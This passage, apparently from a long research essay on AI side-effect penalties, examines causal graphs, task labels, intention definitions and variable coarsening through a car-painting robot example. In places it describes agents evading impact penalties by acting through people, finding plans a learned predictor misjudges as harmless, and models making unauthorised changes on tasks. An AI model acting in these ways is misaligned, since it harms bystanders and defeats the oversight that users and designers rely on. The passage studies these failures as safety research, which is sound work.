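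The approach also depends on the classes, which TurnTrout assumes describe most harmful side effects, at least indirectly, and do not change. An agent that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive incurs no penalty, because the drive is still a hard drive. An agent that has learned not to break up a tile floor might come to classify the floor as a collection of separate tiles. It could then remove the tiles without counting this as breaking anything.

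Whitelisted agents have a further fault, which TurnTrout calls clinginess. If any unlisted change counts against the agent, the agent has a reason to stop other people from making such changes. One version of the remedy in TurnTrout's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, published two weeks later, compares two simulations. In the first, the agent carries out its plan. In the second, it does nothing, but people behave as though they had watched it carry out the plan. Because people act the same way in both simulations, anything the agent causes by influencing them cancels out. This exempts every causal path that passes through a human decision.

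That takes away the agent's reason to restrain people, but it also lets the agent do harm through them. It could threaten someone into breaking the vase without being penalised. TurnTrout couldn't find a value-free way to distinguish forcing a person to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which the person decides to break it. He became more doubtful that any concise rule could avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. The difficulty also arises well outside whitelisting, because many follow-on effects of ordinary tasks depend on somebody's decision. For example, the neighbours hear about the pink car only because its owner chooses to tell them.

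### Predicting what people would object to

In comments on Arbital's low-impact article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that designers don't need to find the rule themselves. The agent could learn to predict human judgements, and avoid changing a variable whenever it predicts that a person, if asked, would call the change problematic. Another Arbital comment on the same side of the debate applies this to the cars. The agent would treat the instruction to paint them pink as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Users would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn from this.

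Christiano argues mainly by comparing this agent with one whose designers built in a measure of impact. Suppose this agent can learn which changes are big but not which ones people consider important, because importance depends on complicated values. If 1% of big changes are important, the agent can at least assign each big change a 1% chance of being important. If it acts cautiously on that estimate, it should do no worse than the agent with the built-in measure. Christiano also thought that learning had a better record than working things out by hand, and that low impact seemed unlikely to have a clean definition.

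Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the article, answered that people can't trust a safety system if they don't understand how it generalises. A predictor trained on labelled examples might learn some peculiar version of "problematic" that matches human judgement until the agent gains new options. The agent would then search those options for plans that score well, and would tend to find the ones the predictor gets wrong. If low impact has a simple core, designers who understood it could check that the agent had learned the right thing. Christiano was also concerned about changes in circumstances, most of all the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, which might be partly optimised to look harmless.

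They also disagreed about how far human checking could make up for a poor predictor. Christiano expected an uncertain agent to mark many variables as possibly problematic and behave accordingly. Yudkowsky imagined ten checkers who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the agent ranked the catastrophic act 1,000th on its list of possible problems, nobody would check it.

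Current language models have learned a lot about what users accept without anyone first defining impact for them, as Christiano hoped. But the models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* sometimes made unauthorised changes even on unambiguous tasks. The result doesn't show whether the models mispredicted their users or could have predicted the objection and acted anyway. The second failure would be a problem for Christiano's proposal even with a perfect predictor.

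The proposal also does not specify whose judgement the agent should predict, and a car's owner may disagree with the owner of the fence next to it. And the agent has to phrase the question in its own variables. If it asks whether it may change the car's paintwork, the owner will say yes. It can ask about the particles only if it represents them separately.

### Business necessity in discrimination law

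In discrimination cases, courts decide which causal paths are lawful, as in Pearl's hiring example. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) connects this practice to causal models. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employment practice can be unlawful if it produces too large a disparity between groups. But the law may allow an employer to use a variable correlated with a protected trait, such as sex or race, if the variable matters enough to the business. Sex could then lawfully influence hiring through a lifting-strength test for a warehouse job, but not for a desk job.

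According to Plečko and Bareinboim, the test is usually worded as a requirement that no less discriminatory practice achieves the same utility. This is a necessity criterion that holds the employer's utility fixed and compares the practices that would achieve it. A court makes the final decision on the exemption, not the party that benefits from it.

Plečko and Bareinboim model this with a standard graph that has a protected trait X, an outcome Y such as salary, and two groups of other variables, W and Z. W contains the mediators, which X may influence, such as education and other job-related information. Z contains variables that are associated with X but not influenced by it. The graph can therefore connect X and Y through a direct path, an indirect path through W, and a non-causal association through Z.

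The designer chooses which of these connections to forbid. A learning algorithm then looks for the most accurate predictor of Y that has no effect along any forbidden connection. The effect along each permitted connection must be the same in the predictor as in the actual outcome. An employer who may take education into account therefore can't use it to widen the gap between groups beyond what education already produces. A task label, as defined so far, sets no such limit, so any effect of the car's colour is exempt, however large.

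Plečko and Bareinboim also measure the tradeoff in prohibiting each connection by dividing the reduction in disparity by the resulting increase in prediction error. On several real datasets, they found that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension. These figures have a legal use because some European Court of Justice rulings accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a justification for a practice, but courts still have to judge how much accuracy is worth giving up.

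The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to drawing the graph in the first place. An arrow from sex to occupation represents sex as a trait that a person has first and that then causes other things. It implies that one could change how sex affects occupation without changing sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. If so, sex is not a separate cause of them. A court that asks whether sex may influence pay "through" occupation has already accepted an account of sex that the parties might dispute.

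This is a stronger objection than the usual complaint that a graph might leave out a variable, because adding variables doesn't answer it. Its force depends on the trait, and it is weaker when an employer reacts to the name on an application, since an experimenter can change the name and nothing else. Nanomachine paint has a milder form of the same problem. The coat of machines is the car's surface, so it doesn't cause the surface to be pink in the way that a spill causes a stain.

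### Scope rules for deployed agents

Companies that deploy AI agents leave much of the labelling to an agreement with the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, introduced a "scope of autonomy" for this purpose, which states which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects the user will accept, and when the model must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model lists the flights, hotel and transfers it proposes and asks the user to confirm a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours.

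Inside the scope, the model should still keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, so that mistakes are recoverable. An effect can therefore have one of three statuses. Booking the flight is part of the task, spending up to $4,000 is a side effect the user accepts, and the model should minimise all other effects. A binary label can't express a side effect that is acceptable up to a limit, which is the kind Taylor and co-authors had in mind when they mentioned money for building materials.

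OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to human intent. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a model still may not exceed the agreed limits, even to serve the user's interests. In one example it describes, a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. OpenAI doesn't give users the power to label every path to the refund as permitted, which is what "by any means" literally does.

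OpenAI has, however, given users more power over side effects. The principle of controlling and communicating side effects used to have root authority, which meant no user or developer could override it. It is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly override a user-level principle, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The practical difference may be small, because users could already agree to a broad scope. Under the new version, the model also must not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This partly addresses TurnTrout's worry about an agent that does its damage through other people.

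OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as a rubric, for use "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". Under this rubric, the model should weigh reversibility, proportion and the risk of bad surprises against finishing the task quickly and well. According to thezvi's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue where OpenAI gives rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves still more of the decision about which paths a task requires to the model.

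An agreement with the user has two weaknesses as a source of labels. First, users can agree to effects that are not theirs to accept. The car's owner can accept paint on the drive but not the loss of a neighbour's fence. The 2025 text calls for methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible, but non-users have no part in setting the scope.

The other weakness is that a scope is mostly a list of resources. OpenAI's 2025 text suggests recording it in fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus a free-text field for further details. Suppose the robot's scope allows a paint sprayer, $200 and one afternoon. Both paints fit within that scope, and only a line in the free-text field, or the robot's general duty to limit side effects, would rule out the particles. Software can easily enforce such a record, but the record specifies little about where an action's effects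 go once the robot has used the permitted tool.

### Choosing the variables and choosing the labels

Someone picks the variables in the graph, and someone marks which paths between them the task requires. These are often different people. For example, an engineer draws the graph and a court rules on it, or a company designs the fields of a scope record and a user fills them in. The person who marks the paths can choose only from those the graph contains.

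Suppose the average predicted scores of men and women in the hiring model differ by 7 points, of which 1 comes directly from sex and 6 come through W. W combines education and a minimum height, which don't influence each other. Education carries 4 of the 6 points and height carries 2. The court decides that education matters to the job but height does not, so it wants to forbid the direct effect and the effect through height, which total 3 points.

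| What the court forbids | Points removed | Points that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| The direct path | 1 | 6 |
| The path through W | 6 | 1 |
| Both paths | 7 | 0 |

No row removes 3 points. If the court permits the path through W, it lets through the 2 points from height. If it forbids the path, it also removes the 4 points from education that it meant to allow. The engineer who combined the two variables ruled out the court's decision without taking any view on height or education. The court might not notice, because the graph doesn't show that W contains a height requirement.

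If the engineer instead keeps education and height separate, a court can still treat them alike by giving both paths the same label. But each separate variable adds a decision for the court. With ten mediators that don't influence one another, there are ten indirect paths to rule on and 1,024 ways to label them. A judge may be willing to rule on all ten for one employer, but a user who wants a car painted will accept whatever grouping of effects the manufacturer has chosen.

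## Does the agent's intention settle which paths are required?

A user who has to label many paths might prefer to take the labels from the agent's own plan. In ordinary speech, a side effect is a result that someone foresees but doesn't aim at. This suggests giving a task label to the paths that the agent uses as means to its goal, and penalising effects along all the others. The car-painting robot earns its reward through the pink colour and normally has no use for self-copying particles, so this rule seems to sort its effects correctly. To apply the rule, we need a test of what an agent uses as a means.

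### What the agent has reason to control

The instrumental control incentive, which came up earlier as a recommender's reason to change its users' tastes, is one such test. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it for an agent that makes a single decision. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected utility. Give a variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let everything else run as it does under the optimal policy. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows:

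E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

In the earlier example where the robot's owner also pays for the particles' gloss, U = 5C + 2R. The robot's best action is particle paint, which scores 7. Holding R at 0 lowers the score to 5, and holding C at 0 lowers it to 2, so the robot has a control incentive on both the colour and the particles. It has none on Y, the change in the surroundings, because it scores 7 whatever happens to the neighbour's fence.

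The graph alone can sometimes rule out such an incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that a control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, runs from the decision through X to the utility. When a graph has such a path, at least one set of equations for that graph produces the incentive, but the path doesn't establish whether the real equations do so or how strong the incentive is. In their recommender example, the posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so a control incentive on those opinions is possible. The graph rules out a control incentive on the user's original opinions because no post can change them.

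### Definitions of intention

Whether an agent would gain from controlling something is a slightly different question from why it acted as it did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would not have acted without it. Their formal version guarantees the effect and checks whether the agent still has a reason to act. An agent intends to affect some variables by doing a if they belong to a set O for which some alternative action a′ satisfies

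E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with O as it would have been under a)]

and no smaller part of O would be enough. Once the variables in O have the values that a would give them, a′ is at least as good.

The definition uses sets of variables because an agent can have several reasons for an action. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would plant the bomb even if it couldn't hurt Sibella, so he doesn't intend her death. If he wants both dead and would plant the bomb for either, he would still have a reason to plant it when one of the deaths was already guaranteed, so by a test on single variables he intends neither. He would lose that reason if both deaths were guaranteed, so under the definition he intends both.

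The alternatives come from a reference set that the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who picks a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job pays the same and would please his parents. If the reference set contains only unemployment, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. If it contains only the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

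*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to particular outcomes. A robotic surgeon may operate on a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, it didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had handled such cases by treating the best outcome the agent thinks possible as the intended one. Ward and colleagues object that this can pick out an outcome the agent has no power over. Their example is a recommender that scores best when its user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under their definition, an agent can intend only what its decision causes, according to its own model of the world. They also prove that intention has the same graphical test as the control incentive, a directed path from the decision through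 the outcome to the utility.

### Reading the labels off the plan

The labels chosen by the robot's designer exempted only 1 of the 11 units of change that particle paint causes. Suppose we instead label as required every path that passes through something the robot uses as a means. If the owner pays only for the colour, the particles are not a means, and the rule gives the same result as the designer's labels. If the owner also pays for the gloss, releasing the particles becomes a means, and the rule exempts all the damage that follows from it.

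A stricter rule that labels a path as required only if everything along it serves the robot's goal would exempt nothing, because the robot gains nothing from the owner's surprise or the neighbours' gossip. The rule would therefore bring back the penalty on total change.

| Rule for task labels | Units exempt if the owner pays only for colour | Units exempt if the owner also pays for gloss |
|---|---|---|
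| The designer's labels | 1 | 1 |
| Paths through any means | 1 | 11 |
| Paths on which everything is a means | 0 | 0 |

The middle rule works only if the robot gains nothing from the harmful path. It is also circular, because the labels depend on the plan and the best plan depends on the labels. With the gloss payment, a robot that plans to use particle paint exempts the particles and scores 7. A robot that plans to use ordinary paint scores 5. Under its labels, switching to particle paint would score 7 − 10β, so it has no reason to switch if β is above 0.2. Both plans are then stable, and the robot scores more if it starts with the harmful one.

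Another problem is that what the agent intends depends on the reference set. The robot with the gloss payment intends both the colour and the particles if the alternative is doing nothing, but only the particles if the alternative is ordinary paint, since either paint would have made the car pink. In the second case, the rule would label the particles as required by the task and leave the colour unlabelled, although the owner asked for a pink car.

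The agent's intention doesn't settle which paths are required, because an agent can plan to use something that the task doesn't require. Intention is more useful for setting prohibitions, where the designer names something the agent may not use as a means. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* takes this approach and describes the result as an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state.

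### Influence as a by-product

In his doctoral thesis, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a broader notion than the control incentive. He calls it the impact incentive, and it covers influence "whether this is instrumental to utility-attainment, or a mere side-effect". The definition needs a baseline policy, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. The agent has an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy moves W further than c from its baseline value:

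E[δ(W under the optimal policy, W under the baseline policy)] > c

Suppose again that the owner doesn't pay for gloss but particle paint saves the robot a little effort. No path leads from the particles to the robot's utility, so the robot has no control incentive on them and doesn't intend to release them. But its best policy releases them, while doing nothing wouldn't, so it has an impact incentive on them. The graphical test for an impact incentive only requires the variable and the utility to both be downstream of the decision, with no need for a path between them.

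In the car-painting graph, the colour, the particles and the change in the surroundings all pass this test. The test gives the designer a list of things the agent might change, but it doesn't show which changes the task requires. In Carey's terms, a penalty on impact also creates a control incentive on the penalised variable, since the agent now gains by keeping it near its baseline.

Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, in which the line between means and by-product depends on what we call the agent. A Q-learner is a program that estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that seeks reward, it has a control incentive on the future state of its environment, because that state affects the reward. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its goal is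 the estimate, which the future state doesn't affect, so its influence on the future counts as a by-product. The program runs the same way under both descriptions, and any harm it does to its environment may be just as optimized for reward.

### The problem of closeness

A similar difficulty arises for the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with a bad effect if the agent doesn't intend that effect as an end or a means and the good outweighs the bad. In a 1967 essay on abortion and double effect, Philippa Foot described cave explorers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite. If they blew him up, they might argue that they intended only to remove him from the opening and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse because the death is too close to what the explorers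 aim at, but that they would struggle to explain how close is too close.

Jonathan Bennett illustrated this point with the example of a bomber who attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale. His plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life the day after the surrender, the plan would have worked just as well. So he can claim not to intend their deaths, just as a pilot can who bombs a factory knowing that the people next door will die. The formal definitions support his claim if the model has separate variables for seeming dead and being dead, because he would still have a reason to drop the bombs if the deaths were guaranteed but the appearance of death was not.

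Warren Quinn replied in 1989 by changing what the agent must not intend. In his version, harming people is harder to justify when the agent deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose, and that involvement harms them. The bomber does intend the explosions to strike the civilians, even if he doesn't need them to die. Quinn also thought harm was harder to justify when the agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the bomber does, than when the agent removes them as an obstacle, as the explorers do.

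Quinn's version corresponds to a choice of variable. A designer who follows it would prohibit the agent from using the person, for example by treating the person's position as delicate, even if the plan includes no injury. But the explorers can redescribe their aim again, without mentioning the man, by saying that they intend only an open exit.

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless examined several attempts to solve the problem and concluded that it is probably intractable. Someone can almost always describe an agent's intention so finely that it no longer includes the harm. They recommend replacing the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it with a related principle that doesn't depend on an intention to harm.

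The legal idea of indirect intent does not solve this problem. It counts an almost certain side effect as intended, so a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money intends the passengers' deaths. By this standard, Foot's explorers intend the death they cause, but the pilot who bombs the factory also intends the deaths he causes, and the doctrine was supposed to treat him differently. And if a path were labelled as part of the task because the agent intended it, as the original proposal suggests, indirect intent would exempt the robot's particles whenever the robot was sure they would spread.

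The problem of closeness arises in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal account. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever sends it round a loop where it will hit one man and stop. One model has a variable for the trolley hitting the man, which causes both his death and the trolley's stopping. If we guarantee only the death, the agent still needs to pull the lever to save the five, so it intends to hit the man but not to kill him. A simpler model has no variable for the hit, so the death itself stops the trolley and the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the simpler model appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

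Finding out which model an agent has can be hard. Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by stating in a prompt that an outcome was guaranteed and checking whether its answer changed. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

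Another test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it. They compare this to a man who runs over a pedestrian without realising that it is his uncle, and so doesn't intend to kill his uncle. But GPT-4 may also have understood the text from the start and become more cautious when it saw the name, which would produce the same result.

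### Two graphs of the same push

Closeness can also defeat a path-specific objective. In the barging experiment, an agent could push a person into a river to open a short way to an ice cream. The original model uses one delicate variable for the person's position, either "path" or "river". Suppose we add a variable for whether the short way is clear. The comparison below is our own derivation from the experiment's rewards.

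We can add the variable in two ways:

- In the chain graph, barging changes the person's position, and the position determines whether the way is clear: barge → position → way clear → reward.
- In the fork graph, barging has two separate results. One is that the way is clear, which leads to the reward. The other is that the person is in the river, which leads nowhere.

Both graphs correctly predict the reward for each of the agent's plans. In each graph, the designer treats the variable for the person's location as delicate and cuts the arrow from barging to that variable.

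In the chain graph, the way then stays blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way, as in the original experiment. In the fork graph, the cut keeps the person out of the river but leaves the arrow from barging to "way clear" in place, so barging is still worth 10 and the agent barges.

| Plan | Actual reward | Score after the cut, chain graph | Score after the cut, fork graph |
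|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short way without barging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then short way | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The cut changes nothing in the fork graph because no path leads from the river to the reward, so even before the cut, the graphical test finds no control incentive on "person in river". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the same result. If we guarantee that the person ends up in the river but leave the way blocked, the agent still does best by barging, whereas if we guarantee a clear way, it can simply walk. So in the fork graph, the agent intends only to clear the way, which is the explorers' excuse. In the chain graph, it intends to move the person as well, because guaranteeing the person's new position also clears the way.

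If we go back to labelling every path that runs through a means as required, the fork graph becomes the safer one. Suppose a side-effect penalty counts the harm to a person who lands in the river. In the chain graph, the person's position is a means, so the rule exempts the harm that follows from it. In the fork graph, being in the river is not a means, so the penalty applies. A designer who uses intention to exempt paths is therefore safer with the fork graph, even though the chain graph is safer for prohibiting them.

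### Variables that describe one event twice

Is the fork graph false, or does it only describe one event in two ways? In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) say that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly describe what happens when someone intervenes. They also say that two variables shouldn't stand for logically related events, because interventions have to be able to set variables independently. For example, a model shouldn't have one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says it loudly, because she can't say it loudly without saying it.

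The fork graph breaks this rule. In the original environment, the person is always either on the path or in the river, so "way clear" and "person in river" describe the same fact. But the path-specific objective sets them separately, making the way clear while keeping the person out of the river. The score of 10 is therefore the reward for walking down the path in a situation that can't occur in that environment, where the path is empty and the person is still standing on it.

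The chain graph also breaks the rule, since the person's position logically determines whether the way is clear. This causes no error there, because the calculation always derives "way clear" from the position, so the two never conflict. Applying the rule strictly and removing the extra variable from either graph restores the original model, in which the agent takes the long way.

Now suppose the person could also stand on the river bank. The way can then be clear with nobody in the river, so the fork graph's score of 10 no longer describes an impossible state. The variables are still logically related, because a person in the river can't be blocking the path. In the graph, the river has no influence on the way. That is correct if a rescuer moves the person from the water to the bank, because the way stays clear, but wrong if the rescuer puts them back on the path. A single variable for the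 person's position, with the values path, river and bank, removes the ambiguity. Cutting the arrow from barging to that variable makes the agent take the long way again.

The rule excludes only models that describe one event twice, so it can't settle the trolley case. A person can survive being hit, and can die without being hit, so the hit and the death are separate events, and a model may have a variable for each. A model with a variable only for the death also satisfies the rule. Whether the agent intends to kill depends on which of these two models is used. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and that a story often doesn't make clear which variables to use. Halpern and Hitchcock compare the modeller to a lawyer who argues in court that faulty brakes caused an accident, and who has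 to be able to justify the model to the other side. There are further criteria for choosing variables.

A designer can replace "person in river" with "person injured" and get the fork graph's result without breaking the rule. Injury and a clear way are logically independent, since someone can be injured while still blocking the path, or step off it unhurt. Barging causes both, and the agent needs only the clear way. If the designer treats injury as delicate and cuts the arrow to it, barging is still worth 10. This graph describes the push correctly, and the agent, like Bennett's bomber, has no use for the harm it does. It barges because the designer chose to protect the person from injury and gave the graph no variable for where the person is standing.

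## What happens to the labels when variables are merged or left out?

Every causal graph, like the barging agent's last one, leaves something out, usually on purpose. In an example from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a modeller merges two doses of medicine into one variable, "treatment", and drops the patient's wealth as irrelevant. This is coarsening, which means replacing a causal model with a less detailed one by merging variables, merging values or leaving variables out.

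Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026) write in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* that a causal model should be "as coarse as possible but not coarser". A smaller graph is easier to read and compute with, and it has fewer paths to label. But a graph can be detailed enough to predict what an action will do and still be too coarse for labeling its paths, as the example of the car-painting robot shows. The calculations about the robot in this section are our own.

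### Merging the colour with the particles

In the detailed graph, the robot's action A affects the colour C and the particles R, and the change in the surroundings is Y = C + 10R. If only the path through the colour has a task label, the penalty is 0 for ordinary paint and 10 for particle paint.

Merging C and R gives a single variable P, "the paint job", which can be untouched, pink, or pink with particles. Y is then 0, 1 or 11, respectively. The only path is A→P→Y, so the designer has one label to give or withhold.

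If the path has the label, all its effects are exempt. Both paints then have a penalty of 0 and a score of 5, whatever the penalty weight β. If particle paint saves the robot 0.1 in effort, the robot will choose it. If the path has no label, the penalties are 1 and 11, so the robot is again penalized for total change and has an incentive to hide the car or leave it unpainted.

The merged model still predicts Y correctly for every action, because P has a value for each combination of C and R that the robot can produce. The merger also meets a demanding technical standard. Nykänen and colleagues define clustering as replacing a set of variables with one node that keeps every arrow entering or leaving the set. They call a set coherent if a path runs from each of its outside causes to each of its outside effects through only members of the set. They prove that if no hidden cause links a coherent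 set to a variable outside it, merging the set doesn't change whether observational data can determine a total effect between two of the other variables.

C and R satisfy both conditions. Their only cause is A, their only effect is Y, and the path A→C→Y runs through the set. Merging them is therefore safe for a statistician who wants the total effect of the robot's action, but not for a designer who wants to exempt 1 unit of that effect and penalise the other 10.

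### Leaving out the particles

If the designer keeps C and leaves R out, the particles still cause damage, so the model needs a direct arrow from A to Y that contributes 10 for particle paint and 0 otherwise. The path A→C→Y keeps its label, but nobody has decided whether the new arrow should have one, so the penalty depends on the default.

Leaving direct arrows unlabelled seems the cautious default, and it gives the right penalties when the designer leaves out R. But if the designer leaves out C instead, the direct arrow carries the one unit of change that comes with a pink car, and the default penalises that change.

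| Graph | Label on the merged path or direct arrow | Penalty, ordinary paint | Penalty, particle paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and R both present | not applicable | 0 | 10 |
| C and R merged into P | yes | 0 | 0 |
| C and R merged into P | no | 1 | 11 |
| R left out | yes | 0 | 0 |
| R left out | no | 0 | 10 |
| C left out | yes | 0 | 10 |
| C left out | no | 1 | 11 |

A direct arrow stands for every route the model leaves out. If those routes need different labels, neither default works. Suppose both paints require rinsing water, which changes the surroundings by 2 units, and the owner accepts this change. If the model leaves out both the water and the particles, the direct arrow represents a change of 2 units for ordinary paint and 12 for particle paint. The designer wants penalties of 0 and 10, but exempting the arrow gives 0 and 0, and penalizing it gives 2 and 12.

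Merging values can have the same result as leaving out a variable. If P records only whether the car is painted, it is the same variable as C, and a direct arrow now represents the particle damage. Merging the two paints into one action, "paint the car", is worse because the difference between them becomes noise in the model, so no choice of labels can give the robot a reason to pick the ordinary paint.

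### The condition for labels to survive

We can state in general when coarse labels can replace detailed ones. Each path from the action to the outcome in the detailed graph has an image in the coarse graph. We find it by deleting the variables that the coarse model leaves out, replacing each merged variable with the node it became part of, and writing that node once where it appears several times in a row. For example, A→C→Y and A→R→Y both have the image A→P→Y.

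The coarse labels match the detailed ones if every detailed path has the same label as the coarse path it maps to. This is possible exactly when all detailed paths that map to the same coarse path share a label.

To prove the first direction, suppose the coarse labels reproduce the detailed ones, and let p and q be detailed paths with the same image x. Then p and q both have the same label as x, so they share a label. For the other direction, suppose detailed paths with the same image always share a label. Then we can give each image the label that its detailed paths share. A coarse path that isn't the image of any detailed path can have either label.

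The two paths in the detailed robot graph can be labelled in four ways. After the merger, we can only label both paths or neither. Merging ten parallel mediators likewise reduces 1,024 possible labellings to two. For the same reason, the court in the hiring example could not forbid the height requirement and allow education.

The argument assumes that the image of a path is a proper path, which may not be true after a careless merger. Suppose the owner dislikes the pink and has the car repainted on Friday. Monday's colour affects the owner's opinion, which affects Friday's colour. If the modeller merges the two colours into one variable, "colour", the graph has a loop from colour to opinion and back. The usual definition of a path-specific effect does not allow loops. Nykänen and colleagues prove that merging a coherent set never creates a loop, because no path can leave such a set and return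 to it.

Merging variables can also create a path that carries no influence. Suppose the modeller combines the car's colour and tyre pressure into one variable, "condition of the car". The robot changes the colour, and tyre pressure affects road noise, so the coarse graph has a path from the robot to road noise. No influence travels along it because colour and tyre pressure don't affect each other. The path's label has no effect on the penalty, but someone may still spend time deciding whether painting the car requires that path.

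Meeting the condition guarantees only that the labels match. Whether the coarse model also predicts the results of interventions correctly is a separate question.

### Separating the effects further downstream

The designer can sometimes keep the merged variable and place the labels later in the graph. Suppose the paint job first has two separate effects. People notice the new colour (N = 1), and particles get into the surroundings (S = 1), with Y = N + 10S. The graph now has two paths, A→P→N→Y and A→P→S→Y, and the designer labels the one through N.

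To calculate the labelled effect of particle paint, we give N the paint job the robot actually did and S the baseline, an untouched car. This gives N = 1, S = 0 and Y = 1. The unlabelled effect is 10, as in the detailed graph. The condition holds because the effects of the colour all pass through N and those of the particles all pass through S. It would fail if the particles also formed a glittering cloud that people noticed, because A→C→N→Y and A→R→N→Y become the same path in the coarser graph but need different labels.

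However, the calculation uses two values of P, one for a painted car and one for an untouched car, so P is a recanting witness. This caused no problem here because the model has no noise, so the designer could paint one car, leave another alone, and know both values of P for every car.

### What experiments can determine

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. They assume that the investigator knows the result of every possible intervention, but can't observe the noise terms. Experiments can't in general determine the effect if there is a variable W with three properties:

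- a chosen path leads from the action to W;
- a chosen path leads from W to the outcome;
- an excluded path also leads from W to the outcome.

If no such variable exists and the noise terms are independent of one another, experiments can determine the effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) expresses the requirement as a rule that each arrow out of the action may carry only one value of the action. In the robot's graph, the arrow from A to P would have to carry both "particle paint" and "do nothing".

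*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* calls W a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, along one path it behaves as if the action had happened and along another as if it hadn't. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* reverses the theorem's meaning by restating it with "there is no node W". The "no" appears to be a slip, because the paper then uses an example of such a node to explain why experiments can't determine its objective.

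Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. It can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. All of these except the headaches affect survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The researcher must then use pneumonia's value with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and its value without AZT for its effect on the antibiotics. This makes pneumonia a recanting witness, so the researcher can't answer the question with experiments. The researcher can answer the same question about painkillers with experiments, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, and so only their value without AZT is needed.

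### A draught in the garage

An example with noise in the painting step shows what goes wrong when P is a witness. Suppose an undetectable draught blows through the robot's one-car garage on half of all afternoons. If the robot leaves the car alone, the old paint sheds dust when the draught blows but not in still air. Particle paint always sheds dust, but the coat comes out even on only half of all afternoons. People come to look only if the car has an even pink coat, and they carry away any dust on their shoes.

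For this example, let N = 1 if people come, S = 1 if the car sheds dust, and Y = 10NS. P now has four values: old paint intact, old paint shedding, an even pink coat, and a patchy pink coat. The designer still labels the path through N.

In experiments where the robot does nothing, nobody comes and Y is 0. When it uses particle paint, there is always dust and people come half the time, so Y averages 5. The total effect is therefore 5.

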